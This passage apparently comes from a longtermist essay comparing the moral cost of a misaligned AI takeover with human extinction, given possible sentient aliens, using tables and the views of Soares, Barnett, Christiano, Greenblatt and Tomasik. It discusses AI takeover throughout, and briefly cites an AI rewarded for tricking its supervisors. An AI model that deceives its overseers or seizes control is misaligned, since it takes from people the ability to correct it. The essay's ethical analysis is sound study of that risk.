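The table uses the same illustrative values as before. Humans and sentient aliens produce 1 per star, unfeeling aliens produce 0, and r is 0.7. The AI also produces 0. The third row uses the lower sentient share that resulted from assuming unfeeling AIs hold a third of alien resources.

| Sentient share (p) | Loss from extinction | Displacement cost | Loss from takeover | Ratio |
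|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.755 | 0.245 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.23 | 0.839 | 0.161 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The commenter's factor of three appears in the first row, where all alien resources go to minds that feel. If that share is 0.35, the working value, most of the difference between the two catastrophes disappears. With Riché's r of 0.84, the ratio would be 6.3 in the first row and 1.4 in the second.

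The ratio rises only because the loss from extinction gets smaller, while the loss from takeover is the same in every row. Sentient aliens are therefore a reason to move effort from preventing pandemics to preventing AI takeover, if a given amount of effort reduces either risk equally, but not a reason to spend more on AI safety at the expense of, say, present-day health care. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, part of Riché's series, similarly argues that if little is lost when humanity fails to expand, preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics becomes much less valuable to people focused on the long-term future.

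Unlike the ratio, the displacement cost also measures what we would gain by keeping an AI on Earth after it had defeated us. Humans still wouldn't expand into space, but aliens could settle the regions the AI would have taken. At p = 0.35, this would preserve value equal to about a quarter of what humans could have produced, and at p = 0 it would preserve none.

### Would an AI catastrophe always keep aliens out?

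Another commenter replied to Evira that many AI catastrophes might be compatible with alien settlement. A single superintelligent AI that kills everyone and then expands would be a serious obstacle, though aliens might be stronger or trade with it. Paul Christiano, Eric Drexler and others have described other ways AI could go wrong, and in some of these it is unclear whether anything would block the aliens. The commenter doubted that anyone should be more than 90% confident about any particular feature of the world after such a catastrophe.

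Suppose an AI catastrophe has an 80% chance of closing the region and otherwise leaves it as open as a pandemic would. If all alien resources go to minds that feel, the AI catastrophe loses 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.86, and the ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.9. At p = 0.35, it falls from 1.32 to 1.26. Uncertainty about whether the AI closes the region therefore affects the ratio much less than uncertainty about sentience does.

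The factor of three also assumes that whoever settles a region first can keep it. If later arrivals could drive out the AI, the loss from displacing aliens would be smaller. But they could presumably drive out human settlers too, which would lower the value of human expansion.

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and settle space in our place. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, points out that the value of preventing human extinction therefore depends on how we would go extinct. A pandemic confined to humans would still allow such a species to evolve, but an AI that took the Earth's matter for its own use would not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new species would settle the region and do as well as humans, and that aliens have their usual chance if it doesn't. With p at 0.35, extinction then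 leaves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.245, or about 0.40, and the ratio rises from 1.3 to about 1.7. Even someone who is sure that aliens feel nothing could then think takeover is worse than extinction, with a ratio of 1.25.

### Would the AI feel anything?

Setting m at zero comes close to Soares's own view. He is about 90% confident that if we produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious, though he says the 90% may be too extreme. He doubts that many evolved species acquired the mental shortcut that he thinks human experience depends on. He thinks machines are even less likely to acquire it, because engineers select them for intelligence rather than for their ability to spread.

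The 1% is the share of misaligned AIs that would feel anything if Soares is right about how consciousness works. The chance that a particular AI would feel something may be higher, because most of his uncertainty is about whether he is right. But even if there is a 10% chance that he is wrong, and every misaligned AI would feel something in that case, the expected share that feel something is at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, compared with our working figure of 0.35 for aliens.

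He also expects an AI's goals to differ from ours more than an alien's would. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens, so he expects them to care about some of the same things, whereas developers train an AI to do well at tasks they choose. He doesn't think developers could fix this by rewarding AIs for reproducing, because the machines would still be built very differently from animals. He expects a misaligned AI to produce something simple and repetitive, and he rates even the conscious AI futures in his outcome table no better than "meh".

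The loss from displacement is greatest if evolved minds are usually sentient and engineered ones usually aren't. For illustration, if alien-held stars are worth 0.9, AI-held stars are worth 0, and r is 0.7, the loss is 0.63. If sentience is common in every kind of capable mind, the values might be 0.9 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.13 with the same r. If sentience is rare everywhere, the values might be 0.1 and 0, and the loss is 0.07. If someone becomes more confident that aliens are sentient because intelligence in general seems to produce sentience, they should raise m too.

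Schneider's argument that most civilisations give way to machines also makes the difference between aliens and AIs smaller. If she is right, a misaligned AI would mostly take space that the aliens' machines would have used, and those machines would be engineered too. They would be better than ours only if at least some aliens chose successors that feel, or kept enough control to correct a bad choice.

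### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues for a much higher m in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. An AI that wants paperclips might get conscious satisfaction from making them, just as a person might from owning a luxury watch. Barnett doesn't think wanting a watch is much worthier than wanting a paperclip. He also suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, and notes that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which AIs could do in the same way. One such theory, global workspace theory, holds that a mental state is conscious when its contents are available throughout the mind.

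Barnett doubts that humans in control of their AIs would do better. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans mostly create other conscious creatures to use them, as in farming. He expects people to spend their new wealth mainly on their own consumption. Whether the AIs serving them feel anything would then depend on whether feeling machines are cheaper to run, as it would for AIs serving another AI. He concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral, but he still favours it for the sake of people alive now.

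If Barnett is right that m is about equal to h, takeover loses almost nothing on the total view, and it is better than extinction by the share of value that aliens wouldn't recover. But his efficiency argument applies to aliens too. If efficiency determines how many minds are sentient in every civilisation, h, a and m are about equal, and extinction loses 30% of that value at r = 0.7 because some of the region stays empty.

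One critic commented on the essay that most future minds will probably not come from economic production. The critic expects people to compete for things like land on Earth, and doubts that computing power will become the main status symbol unless people reflect heavily, in which case they would probably become more altruistic too. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman asks whether a world run by a misaligned AI "rounds to zero". A commenter there gives a similar answer, expecting more than half of the computing resources in human-held galaxies to be used as careful reflection recommends, since people who never reflect probably don't care about using distant galaxies.

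I think this is a good reply to the argument from consumption. Someone who wants a bigger house has little use for a second galaxy, so the people who decide what happens there will mostly be those with some larger purpose for it. The reply doesn't apply to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which would use every galaxy it could reach whether or not anyone there felt anything.

More recent work on AI consciousness does not show whether Soares or Barnett is right. Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about consciousness in today's chips, and they argue that mimicry makes an AI's human-like talk poor evidence that it feels. But a misaligned AI that spent a million years exploring and repairing itself would have abilities that could not be explained as mimicry for a human audience. By their reasoning, it might then deserve the same presumption of consciousness as an alien probe.

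### Christiano's good successors

Barnett was partly answering *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later essay written with help from language models, describes Christiano's essay as a 2018 piece on whether an unaligned AI could be valuable even by our own standards. Christiano thinks people who would be happy for AI to inherit the universe are comparing AIs to children. He thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange version of profit.

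Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish from the question of whether it wants things that we would be glad for it to get. He thinks what the AI wants matters much more for the long-run future. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that an AI whose projects happened to include conscious beings would probably still create little of value, because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

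In the earlier illustration of happy minds and feeling workers, humans averaged 10.9 per star. An AI that used every star for feeling workers would produce 1 per star, about 9% of the human figure, even though all of its minds could feel. Aliens averaged 1.99, so with r at 0.7 they would produce 1.39 without the AI. Displacing the aliens would therefore lose 0.39, less than 4% of what humans would have produced, so takeover is only 1.04 times as bad as extinction.

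He does describe one unaligned successor he might accept. Engineers would simulate the Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation, and hand it control of the real world only if it seemed nice, meaning that it would give others the same chance if it faced extinction. His argument relies on the golden rule and on cooperation between civilisations that can't communicate. If many civilisations follow this policy, one that fails to align its AI may still hand the future to someone worthwhile, and may benefit in turn when others do the same. He would still strongly prefer an aligned AI, since people who control their AI can decide later whether to hand over power.

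One reader of Christiano's essay wrote that if valuable alien life could exist in the part of the universe we can affect, a worthless AI that expands is much worse than "blowing ourselves up with nukes". Whether it is much worse depends on how likely the aliens are to arrive and how much value they would create.

### Are aliens closer to us than our own AIs?

In an exchange with Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated that aliens in control of the universe would produce 50–90% of the value that humans would, and that AIs that had seized power would produce 10–30%. He rated aliens below humans mainly because they might be sadistic or lack empathy.

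Barnett called preferring aliens to AIs "pretty bizarre". Developers train AIs on human writing and will try to give them good values, whereas no such process connects us to aliens. He thought the preference was a bit like preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants, and suspected a bias towards biological or evolved beings.

Greenblatt answered that he was talking only about AIs that take over. If an AI seizes power against its makers' wishes, their attempt to give it good values has probably failed. He asked Barnett to imagine an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text and is later trained in a way that rewards it for tricking its supervisors. He considered this somewhat worse than the typical case. He also said aliens are in a position similar to ours, so we should be fairly content to swap places with them. He said he feels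 this less strongly about AIs.

Barnett did not think a takeover was strong evidence that an AI had bad values. He pointed out that evolution also rewards deception, and that humans often mislead one another about their motives. Anyone who distrusts AIs for being ruthless therefore has the same reason to distrust aliens.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed less about AI than their argument suggests. When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett valued unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15% of aligned AI built tomorrow, which is within Greenblatt's range. Barnett's figure partly reflects his concern for people and communities that exist now, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Their main disagreement seems to be about aliens. Greenblatt thinks aliens would probably do much better than a rogue AI, and Barnett sees no reason to expect that.

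Greenblatt is right that we should judge only the AIs that succeed in taking over. Barnett's point about training data still matters somewhat, because even an AI that learned to deceive us would have learned human ideas about what is worth having. But it could know those ideas without caring about them, and we can't tell from either argument whether the AI or the aliens would feel anything.

### When takeover would be better than extinction

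On the total view, takeover is better than extinction when m > r·a, meaning the AI would produce more value than we would expect aliens to produce without it. The first row of the table uses the middle of each of Greenblatt's ranges, and the other rows change one or more inputs. Human control is worth 1 in every row.

| Case | r | a | m | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
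| Middle of both ranges | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Worst aliens, best AI | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Best aliens, worst AI | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Aliens seldom come | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Aliens produce nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If r is 0.7, extinction is a smaller loss than takeover anywhere in Greenblatt's ranges. In the last row, takeover is better by 0.2 because the AI does a little good with space that would otherwise be worthless. The fourth row shows the same result for people who expect few aliens.

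Greenblatt doesn't say whether his 50–90% allows for aliens who feel nothing. If it covers only aliens who feel, and those who feel nothing are worth 0, then at p = 0.35 the average star held by aliens is worth 0.35 × 0.7, or about 0.25. Extinction then leaves an expected 0.17 per star, slightly less than the 0.2 expected if the AI takes over. Extinction and AI takeover are equally bad when p is about 0.41. But the AI might also feel nothing. If a 50% chance of that halved m to 0.1, extinction would again be the smaller loss, by 0.07.

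The commenter in Neyman's discussion considers a misaligned AI somewhat worse than extinction that leaves no civilisation from Earth, because aliens might otherwise settle the space, but considerably better than space that nobody uses. In this report's notation, m is positive but less than r·a. The commenter attributes perhaps half of the AI's value to acausal trade, cooperation in which civilisations that can't communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. Another participant replied that the AI's expected value may be negative, partly because of the suffering it could cause.

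Acausal trade could also add to the loss from displacing aliens. A commenter on Evira's post suggested that if we avoid taking space from aliens whose values differ from ours, distant civilisations are more likely to do the same for those who share our values. On this argument, even aliens that aren't sentient could matter as trading partners, because trade requires goals and choices but not experience. Only people who accept evidential decision theory or something like it should count this benefit.

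The condition m > r·a also ignores people alive today. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that it makes little practical difference whether we expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of them. In a population of eight billion, that would be 2 billion or 7.2 billion deaths, while human extinction would kill all eight billion. Someone who cares only about existing people might therefore prefer takeover to extinction whatever aliens are like, unless the survivors' lives under the AI would be bad enough to outweigh the lives saved. On the total view, those deaths hardly affect the comparison, because so many more lives could be lived in space.

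## When would sentient aliens make the future worse?

If alien lives contain more bad than good, s is negative, and human expansion adds more value the more resources aliens would use for minds that feel. This reverses the earlier result, which assumed that sentient aliens produce something of value. Suppose, for illustration, that a star is worth 1 if humans hold it, −1 if aliens use it for minds that feel, and 0 if aliens use it without any such minds. With r at 0.7, human expansion then adds 1 + 0.7p per star. That is 1 if no alien resources go to minds that feel, about 1.25 at the working value of p = 0.35, and 1.7 if all of them do.

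If sentient aliens would experience more misery than happiness, human expansion is worth more than it would be in an empty universe, because it prevents some of that misery as well as creating happiness. In that case, it would be better if the aliens felt nothing, since the stars they took would be no worse than unused ones.

### How alien lives could be worse than nothing

Soares thinks the best and the worst futures aliens might produce would both probably come from conscious aliens. Aliens whose goals overlap with ours are more likely to care about things like pleasure and pain, and could produce a great deal of either. He guesses that this overlap does more good than harm, but points out that a species can be both sentient and sadistic, as humans show.

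Soares's rough odds imply about a 5% chance that an alien future is worse than an empty region. If all such futures come from sentient species, and 35% of species are sentient, then about 15% of sentient species produce one. If the other 85% produce a value of 1 per star, the average is negative if the bad futures are worth less than about −5.7 per star. Soares's category of bad futures ranges from slightly worse than nothing to just short of the worst physically possible, so his odds alone don't determine the sign of s. His best guess is that an alien future is much better than an empty one.

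Risk-averse people could treat s as negative even when its ordinary average is positive. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that even people who accept the total view should use a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst cases, and that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. If the bad 15% produced −4 per star, the ordinary average would be 0.25, but treating the bad cases as twice as likely would lower it to −0.5. The same caution would lower the value of human expansion, which could also go badly.

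Aliens could cause a great deal of suffering without being cruel. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways an advanced civilisation might do so as a side effect. It could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what other aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. It could also run "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that do useful work and resemble the pain systems in our own brains. In an essay reprinted by Hot Air (2018), Phil Torres suggests that as species grow apart, some may begin to doubt that the others are conscious, and so not care about harming them. If the doubters were wrong, this could cause suffering on a huge scale.

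In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Anthony DiGiovanni suggests that s could be negative even if happiness and suffering count equally. Many people think a very good future needs many ingredients, perhaps including variety, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure, but severe suffering needs hardly any ingredients. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of intense mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is very bad. Aliens who lacked a few of the ingredients might then produce far less good than humans and nearly as much bad. If humans produce 3 units of good and 1 of bad per star, such aliens might produce 0.5 of good and 0.9 of bad, for a net value of −0.4.

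A hedonist can reject this argument, because pleasure may be as simple as pain. Another reply is that many agents will deliberately try to make the world good and few will try to make it bad. DiGiovanni quotes Christiano making a similar point about the human future. This reply applies to aliens only if what they try to create is also good by our standards.

Conflict could also cause suffering. Tomasik notes that rival AIs might prepare for war by simulating many battles in enough detail that the simulated fighters could suffer. A civilisation might threaten to hurt minds that its rival cares about. One commenter on DiGiovanni's critique thought compassion could therefore make such conflicts worse. The commenter also thought space full of aliens indifferent to welfare might be better than space full of compassionate humans whose AIs get drawn into escalating conflicts.

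Soares expects little violence between civilisations that have both reached the limits of technology, because neither could easily destroy the other and both would gain more from trade. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, also finds the idea of a war of all against all in space unpersuasive, though it accepts that any discussion of expansion should include risks of suffering. DiGiovanni is less confident about cooperation, because game theory gives several reasons why rational agents can fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

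### When happiness cannot make up for suffering

Two people can agree about everything aliens will do and still disagree about whether s is negative. In an earlier illustration, humans produced 3 units of good and 1 of bad per star, while aliens produced 1.2 of good and 0.8 of bad. Suppose these aliens are sentient, and let a unit of bad count w times as much as a unit of good. A human-held star is then worth 3 − w, and an alien-held star is worth 1.2 − 0.8w.

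| Weight on suffering (w) | Human-held star | Star held by sentient aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2.8 |
| 10 | −7 | −6.8 |

The gap in value between a human-held star and an alien-held one narrows as w, the weight on suffering, rises. At w = 1, the gap is 1.6. At w = 2, human expansion is good and alien expansion is bad, but the gap falls to 1.4. At w = 4, both are bad, and although alien expansion is twice as bad, the gap is only 1. Above w = 9, human expansion is worse, because happiness hardly counts any more and humans produce more suffering per star. A stronger concern for suffering can therefore weaken the case for displacing sentient aliens.

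On the most extreme views, no amount of happiness can offset severe suffering. In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik compares expansion to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. DiGiovanni defends such views by comparing two worlds. In the first, everyone is very happy and nobody suffers. The second contains a larger number of people who only suffer, and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If enough happiness can offset any suffering, the second world is better as long as that population is large enough. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni thinks it is a good reason to reject the idea that happiness can always compensate for suffering.

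Critics reply that nobody can imagine how much happiness a galaxy could hold, so we should not trust intuitions that dismiss that happiness. DiGiovanni answers that we may also be biased the other way, because evolution favours creatures that consider life worth living however good or bad it is.

A second objection is that pain comes in degrees. If no amount of happiness can offset torture, but enough happiness can offset a slightly milder pain, then a tiny difference in intensity makes an unlimited moral difference. DiGiovanni replies that this objection has the same structure as arguments for giving up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one, and many people reject those arguments. His reply shows that his critics have a similar problem, but it does not make a sharp boundary between the two pains easier to accept.

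### If human expansion adds suffering too

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that human expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness. Humans might spread wild animals to other planets, or run the same kinds of simulations and subroutines that aliens might. DiGiovanni conservatively supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans would spread wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. Even that small chance would add, on average, one Earth's worth of wildlife.

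Humans might also rescue alien animals from suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that such rescues could prevent more suffering than human expansion causes, assuming that our descendants spend 40 times as many resources on helping others as on harming them. DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 10 is the most we should assume, and at that ratio the estimate counts against expansion. Tomasik adds that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used the rest for computing could run so many minds that it would probably increase total suffering even if it rescued every alien animal it found.

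Suppose, then, that a human-held star is worth −1 and a star that aliens use for minds that feel is worth −k, so that k says how many times worse the aliens are. A star without feeling minds is worth 0. Human expansion now changes the total by

−1 + r·p·k

With r = 0.7 and k = 2, human expansion reduces suffering only if p is above about 0.71. At p = 0.35, it changes the total by −0.51 per star, so it prevents about half as much suffering as it causes. The table gives the value of k at which human expansion leaves total suffering unchanged.

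| r | p = 0.35 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Finnveden, rounded) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| 0.84 (Riché) | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 1 (Hanson and colleagues, implied) | 2.9 | 1.43 | 1 |

When r is 0.7 and k is below about 1.43, no value of p is high enough, because some of the region would stay empty without humans. If no aliens ever come, human expansion adds the full −1. An empty universe therefore makes expansion more valuable on the total view but more harmful on a strongly suffering-focused one.

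DiGiovanni similarly says that someone who expects human expansion to be bad should still want it only if expansion by others would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the chance that others expand. He considers even this condition slightly too generous to human expansion, because a new species on Earth would need millions of years to reach the stars and aliens might need billions to arrive, so neither could settle as much of the region as humans could.

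These calculations assume that humans use all their resources for sentient minds. Suppose instead that humans and aliens both use 35% of their resources this way, and that a star used for sentient minds is worth −1 in human hands and −2 in alien hands. Human expansion then changes the total by −0.35 + 0.49, or +0.14, so it reduces suffering. On a suffering-focused view, a low p counts against expansion only if the reason for it applies to aliens but not to our own successors. A general doubt about whether machines can feel lowers the human and alien terms by the same proportion, so expansion reduces suffering whenever k is above 1.43.

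### Are humans more compassionate than aliens?

Tomasik expects humans to be kinder than most aliens, partly because we seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He thinks this is probably because we raise our young and trade with one another, but admits that any advanced species may share some of these traits. In a passage quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, he says that a civilisation descended from bonobos might be kinder than ours, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less kind.

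His other reason is that people usually agree with the morals of the society that raised them. That would lead us to approve of a human future, but our approval is weak evidence that it would contain less suffering, since many people today approve of practices that cause a great deal of suffering. DiGiovanni adds that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large rise in human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee factory farming. He expects people to find it harder to sympathise with digital minds than with animals.

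Tomasik also gives a reason to expect human expansion to cause more suffering than alien expansion. Humans tend to simulate things that resemble themselves and the animals they know, so their simulations are more likely to be sentient than those of a random alien species. Part of this argument is factual, since we know that brains like ours can feel, which makes a close copy a better candidate for sentience than an alien design. The other part depends on which minds we would count as suffering. If no sharp fact settles whether a strange system suffers, we will recognise suffering more readily in minds like our own. Someone who thinks there is always such a fact should give this second part no weight, because a mind can suffer whether or not we recognise it.

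He uses made-up numbers to test the idea that humans are kinder than aliens. Suppose human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering in a settled region and aliens would cause 1. Human expansion is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But competition or a rogue AI may stop humane values from guiding human expansion. If the chance of that is 50%, and the result would be as bad as alien expansion, then human expansion causes an expected 0.75 units of suffering and is better only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%.

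In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering about why we see no aliens, Tomasik puts the chance that aliens would settle space in our place at no more than about 70%. His figure is this high partly because new stars may keep forming for trillions of years, giving other civilisations a long time to arise. At 70%, human expansion reduces suffering only if the chance that humane values lose control is below 40%.

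If Tomasik's figure of 1 for aliens applies only to sentient aliens, the case for humans gets much weaker. With p at 0.35, aliens would cause an expected 0.245 of suffering, less than the 0.5 that humans would cause even if humane values kept control. Tomasik might use a higher p, since he thinks consciousness is moderately likely to be common among intelligent civilisations.

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can show that aliens would be much worse than humans. If concern for strangers comes from evolved cooperation and careful thought, aliens would plausibly have about as much of it as we do. If it depends on unusual features of human culture, they may have less, although other species could develop similar cultures for economic reasons. He thinks this uncertainty is a reason to work on improving future lives rather than on ensuring that humans survive.

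One commenter on his critique argued that the aliens who reach us may be worse than average. A civilisation that values spreading life whatever its quality will probably expand further than one that expands only when it expects the new lives to be good. If so, both r and k could be higher than we would guess from a typical species. A reply suggested that evolution may not be able to produce such a strong desire to spread life, and that a group with other aims might take control of a civilisation before that desire became dominant. Even if the commenter is right, humans would have to expand into space that these aliens also wanted, and fighting over it could cause more suffering than the aliens would have caused alone.

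### Aliens who leave most stars alone

The calculations also assume that aliens who settle a star use it intensively. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) considers "quiet expansionist" aliens, who spread widely but make no visible changes to the regions they control. They would let life evolve there but stop any new civilisation from becoming powerful enough to rival them. They might stay spread thin to avoid internal conflict, or leave young civilisations alone to study them. Such aliens could already be here. Vinding argues that people dismiss this scenario too easily, but does not claim it is the most likely one.

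On a suffering-focused view, quiet aliens, even if they are sentient, could be far better than aliens who use more resources. If aliens who used all of a star's resources would be worth −2 per star, quiet aliens who used one per cent would be worth about −0.02, so displacing them would prevent almost no suffering. However, quiet aliens would leave wild animals to suffer on any planet where life evolved. If they already controlled our region, they would presumably decide whether humans could expand at all, so humans might not displace them.

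The main objection is that aliens would have little reason to leave so many resources unused. Reducing Suffering's essay argues that aliens who left the stars around us untouched to study us would give up an astronomical amount of computing power, worth far more than anything they could learn. It also argues that if civilisations are common, the few that want to use everything should come to dominate. The quiet aliens Vinding describes would prevent this by suppressing rivals before they could spread, but only if the quiet aliens arrived first.

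*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* also quotes Vinding's warning that AI safety work aimed only at human survival or human suffering would probably neglect our effects on "other cosmic agents". The calculation above counts aliens only as a source of suffering that humans might remove. Humans or their AIs could also harm aliens, trade with them or persuade them to treat their own simulated minds better. Tomasik thinks such improvements could be possible, because two civilisations can usually both gain from a bargain. If persuasion works, humans may be able to reduce alien suffering without taking the aliens' space.

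### Would an unfeeling AI do good by displacing them?

If sentient aliens make the future worse, an unfeeling AI that took their space would seem to make it better. With p = 0.35 and k = 2, an alien-held star is worth −0.7 on average, and with r = 0.7 the aliens' expected contribution is −0.49. If the AI produced nothing good or bad, the displacement cost would be −0.49, so displacing the aliens would be a gain.

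That gain disappears if the AI creates minds that suffer. Tomasik argues that an AI intelligent enough to fill a galaxy with paperclips would do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. Bostrom has suggested that an AI might simulate humans in enough detail for them to be conscious, and destroy them once it had learned what it wanted. An AI that expected to meet aliens would have reason to simulate them too.

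Suppose that minds created by the AI would suffer as much per star as alien minds. The AI would then cause less suffering than the aliens only if it used less than r·p, or about 24.5%, of its resources for such minds. This threshold is below 35% because the AI would settle every star in the region, whereas aliens would eventually settle only 70% of them. An AI with the same sentient share as the aliens would therefore cause more suffering.

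Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would fall above or below that threshold. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether human-controlled or uncontrolled AIs would cause more suffering. DiGiovanni very tentatively considers it plausible that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If humans would cause 1 unit of suffering per star and the AI 0.9, the AI would still cause nearly twice the 0.49 we would expect from aliens.

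Soares's low estimate of how often misaligned AIs are conscious does not settle this, because an AI that isn't conscious could still create minds that are. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) treats both misaligned AI and human expansion as possible causes of suffering on a cosmic scale. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), argue that superintelligent AI could help prevent such suffering as well as cause it. A takeover would remove that possible remedy, because an AI that has escaped human control would have no particular reason to help.

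Unfeeling aliens could create suffering minds for the same reasons. This would raise p, which depends on how resources are used, not on whether the founders are sentient. We had assumed that 65% of alien resources go to no feeling minds. If a fifth of those resources go to minds that suffer instead, p rises from 0.35 to 0.48, and with k = 2, human expansion changes the total by −0.33 instead of −0.51. Unfeeling aliens are therefore better for the future than sentient ones only if they also create few minds that can suffer.

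Conflict could make the AI's effect even worse. The AI would eventually share a border with aliens it had not displaced, and they might fight or threaten each other. The aliens at the border would be those that expand most aggressively, and perhaps those least concerned about how a war would harm simulated or living minds.

Moral uncertainty also counts against treating such a takeover as good. On the total view, with humans and sentient aliens both worth 1 per star, a takeover by an AI that produces nothing loses 1 per star. On the suffering-focused view used here, it gains 1 per star by preventing the suffering that humans would have caused. Someone who divides their confidence equally between the two views, and measures both in the same units, gets zero. A small chance that the AI creates suffering minds then makes the result negative. DiGiovanni points out that people who hold the total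 view should also make some allowance for suffering-focused views. That gives them a reason to worry about suffering in human expansion, but little reason to welcome an AI whose effects on suffering nobody can predict.

Some people think humans should survive because they could learn more and stop expanding if expansion turned out to be bad. Tomasik doubts that future people would choose well, since most would probably use any new source of computing power to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. His doubt weakens this argument, but an AI takeover would end humans' chance to correct a mistake about aliens, sentience or ethics.

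Both Tomasik and DiGiovanni oppose trying to cause human extinction, even though they expect human expansion to add suffering. DiGiovanni says that such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and could lead to other catastrophes. Tomasik compares the conflict with supporters of expansion to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game, the best strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik would let others pursue expansion if they accepted stronger protections against suffering. He thinks this compromise has a good chance of giving people who want to prevent suffering much of what they want, since they have almost no chance of stopping expansion altogether.

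## What should people do while the question is unresolved?

Donors and governments have to choose which risks to reduce long before anyone can find out whether aliens are sentient. On the total view, the best choice can depend on the sentient share, p. Suppose a star is worth 1 in the hands of humans or sentient aliens, 0 in the hands of unfeeling aliens and 0.2 in the hands of a misaligned AI, and that r is 0.7. If one unit is one per cent of what humans could achieve in the contested region, lowering the risk of extinction by a percentage point is worth 1 − 0.7p units, while lowering the risk of AI takeover by a point is worth 0.8 units, whatever aliens are like.

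Preventing extinction and preventing takeover are equally important when p is about 0.29. If p is lower, preventing extinction comes first, because aliens would do less good with the space than the AI would; if it is higher, preventing takeover comes first. The working value of 0.35 is above this threshold, but the figure of 0.23, which allows for aliens who lost their space to unfeeling AIs, is below it. Soares's odds are much too rough for us to know which side of the threshold p is on.

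With these values for humans and aliens, the threshold is m/r, so it also depends on how much good the AI would do.

| Value of an AI-held star (m) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.84 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

In the online symposium that Tremlett organised in 2025, MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that an AI takeover would lead to a lot of conscious AIs. This surprised David Manheim, who expected non-conscious systems to be simpler and more useful. People who agree with MacAskill have more reason to use the lower rows, although his 80% is not an estimate of m, because conscious AIs might have neutral or miserable lives.

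### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold compares a one-point cut in extinction risk with a one-point cut in takeover risk, but the same money may not cut both by the same amount. If it can remove more than about 2.7 points of extinction risk for every point of takeover risk it could remove instead, extinction risk takes priority at every value of p. If it can remove fewer than 0.8, takeover risk takes priority at every value of p. The sentient share changes the order only when the ratio is between those limits.

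The size of each risk also matters because it limits how much people can gain by reducing it. MacAskill put the chance of an event this century that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species ever evolves on Earth again, at perhaps 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that a misaligned AI destroys the biosphere at about 90% unless governments enforce a global moratorium. At p = 0.35, eliminating a 5% extinction risk would gain 3.8 units, whereas eliminating a 10% takeover risk would gain 8.

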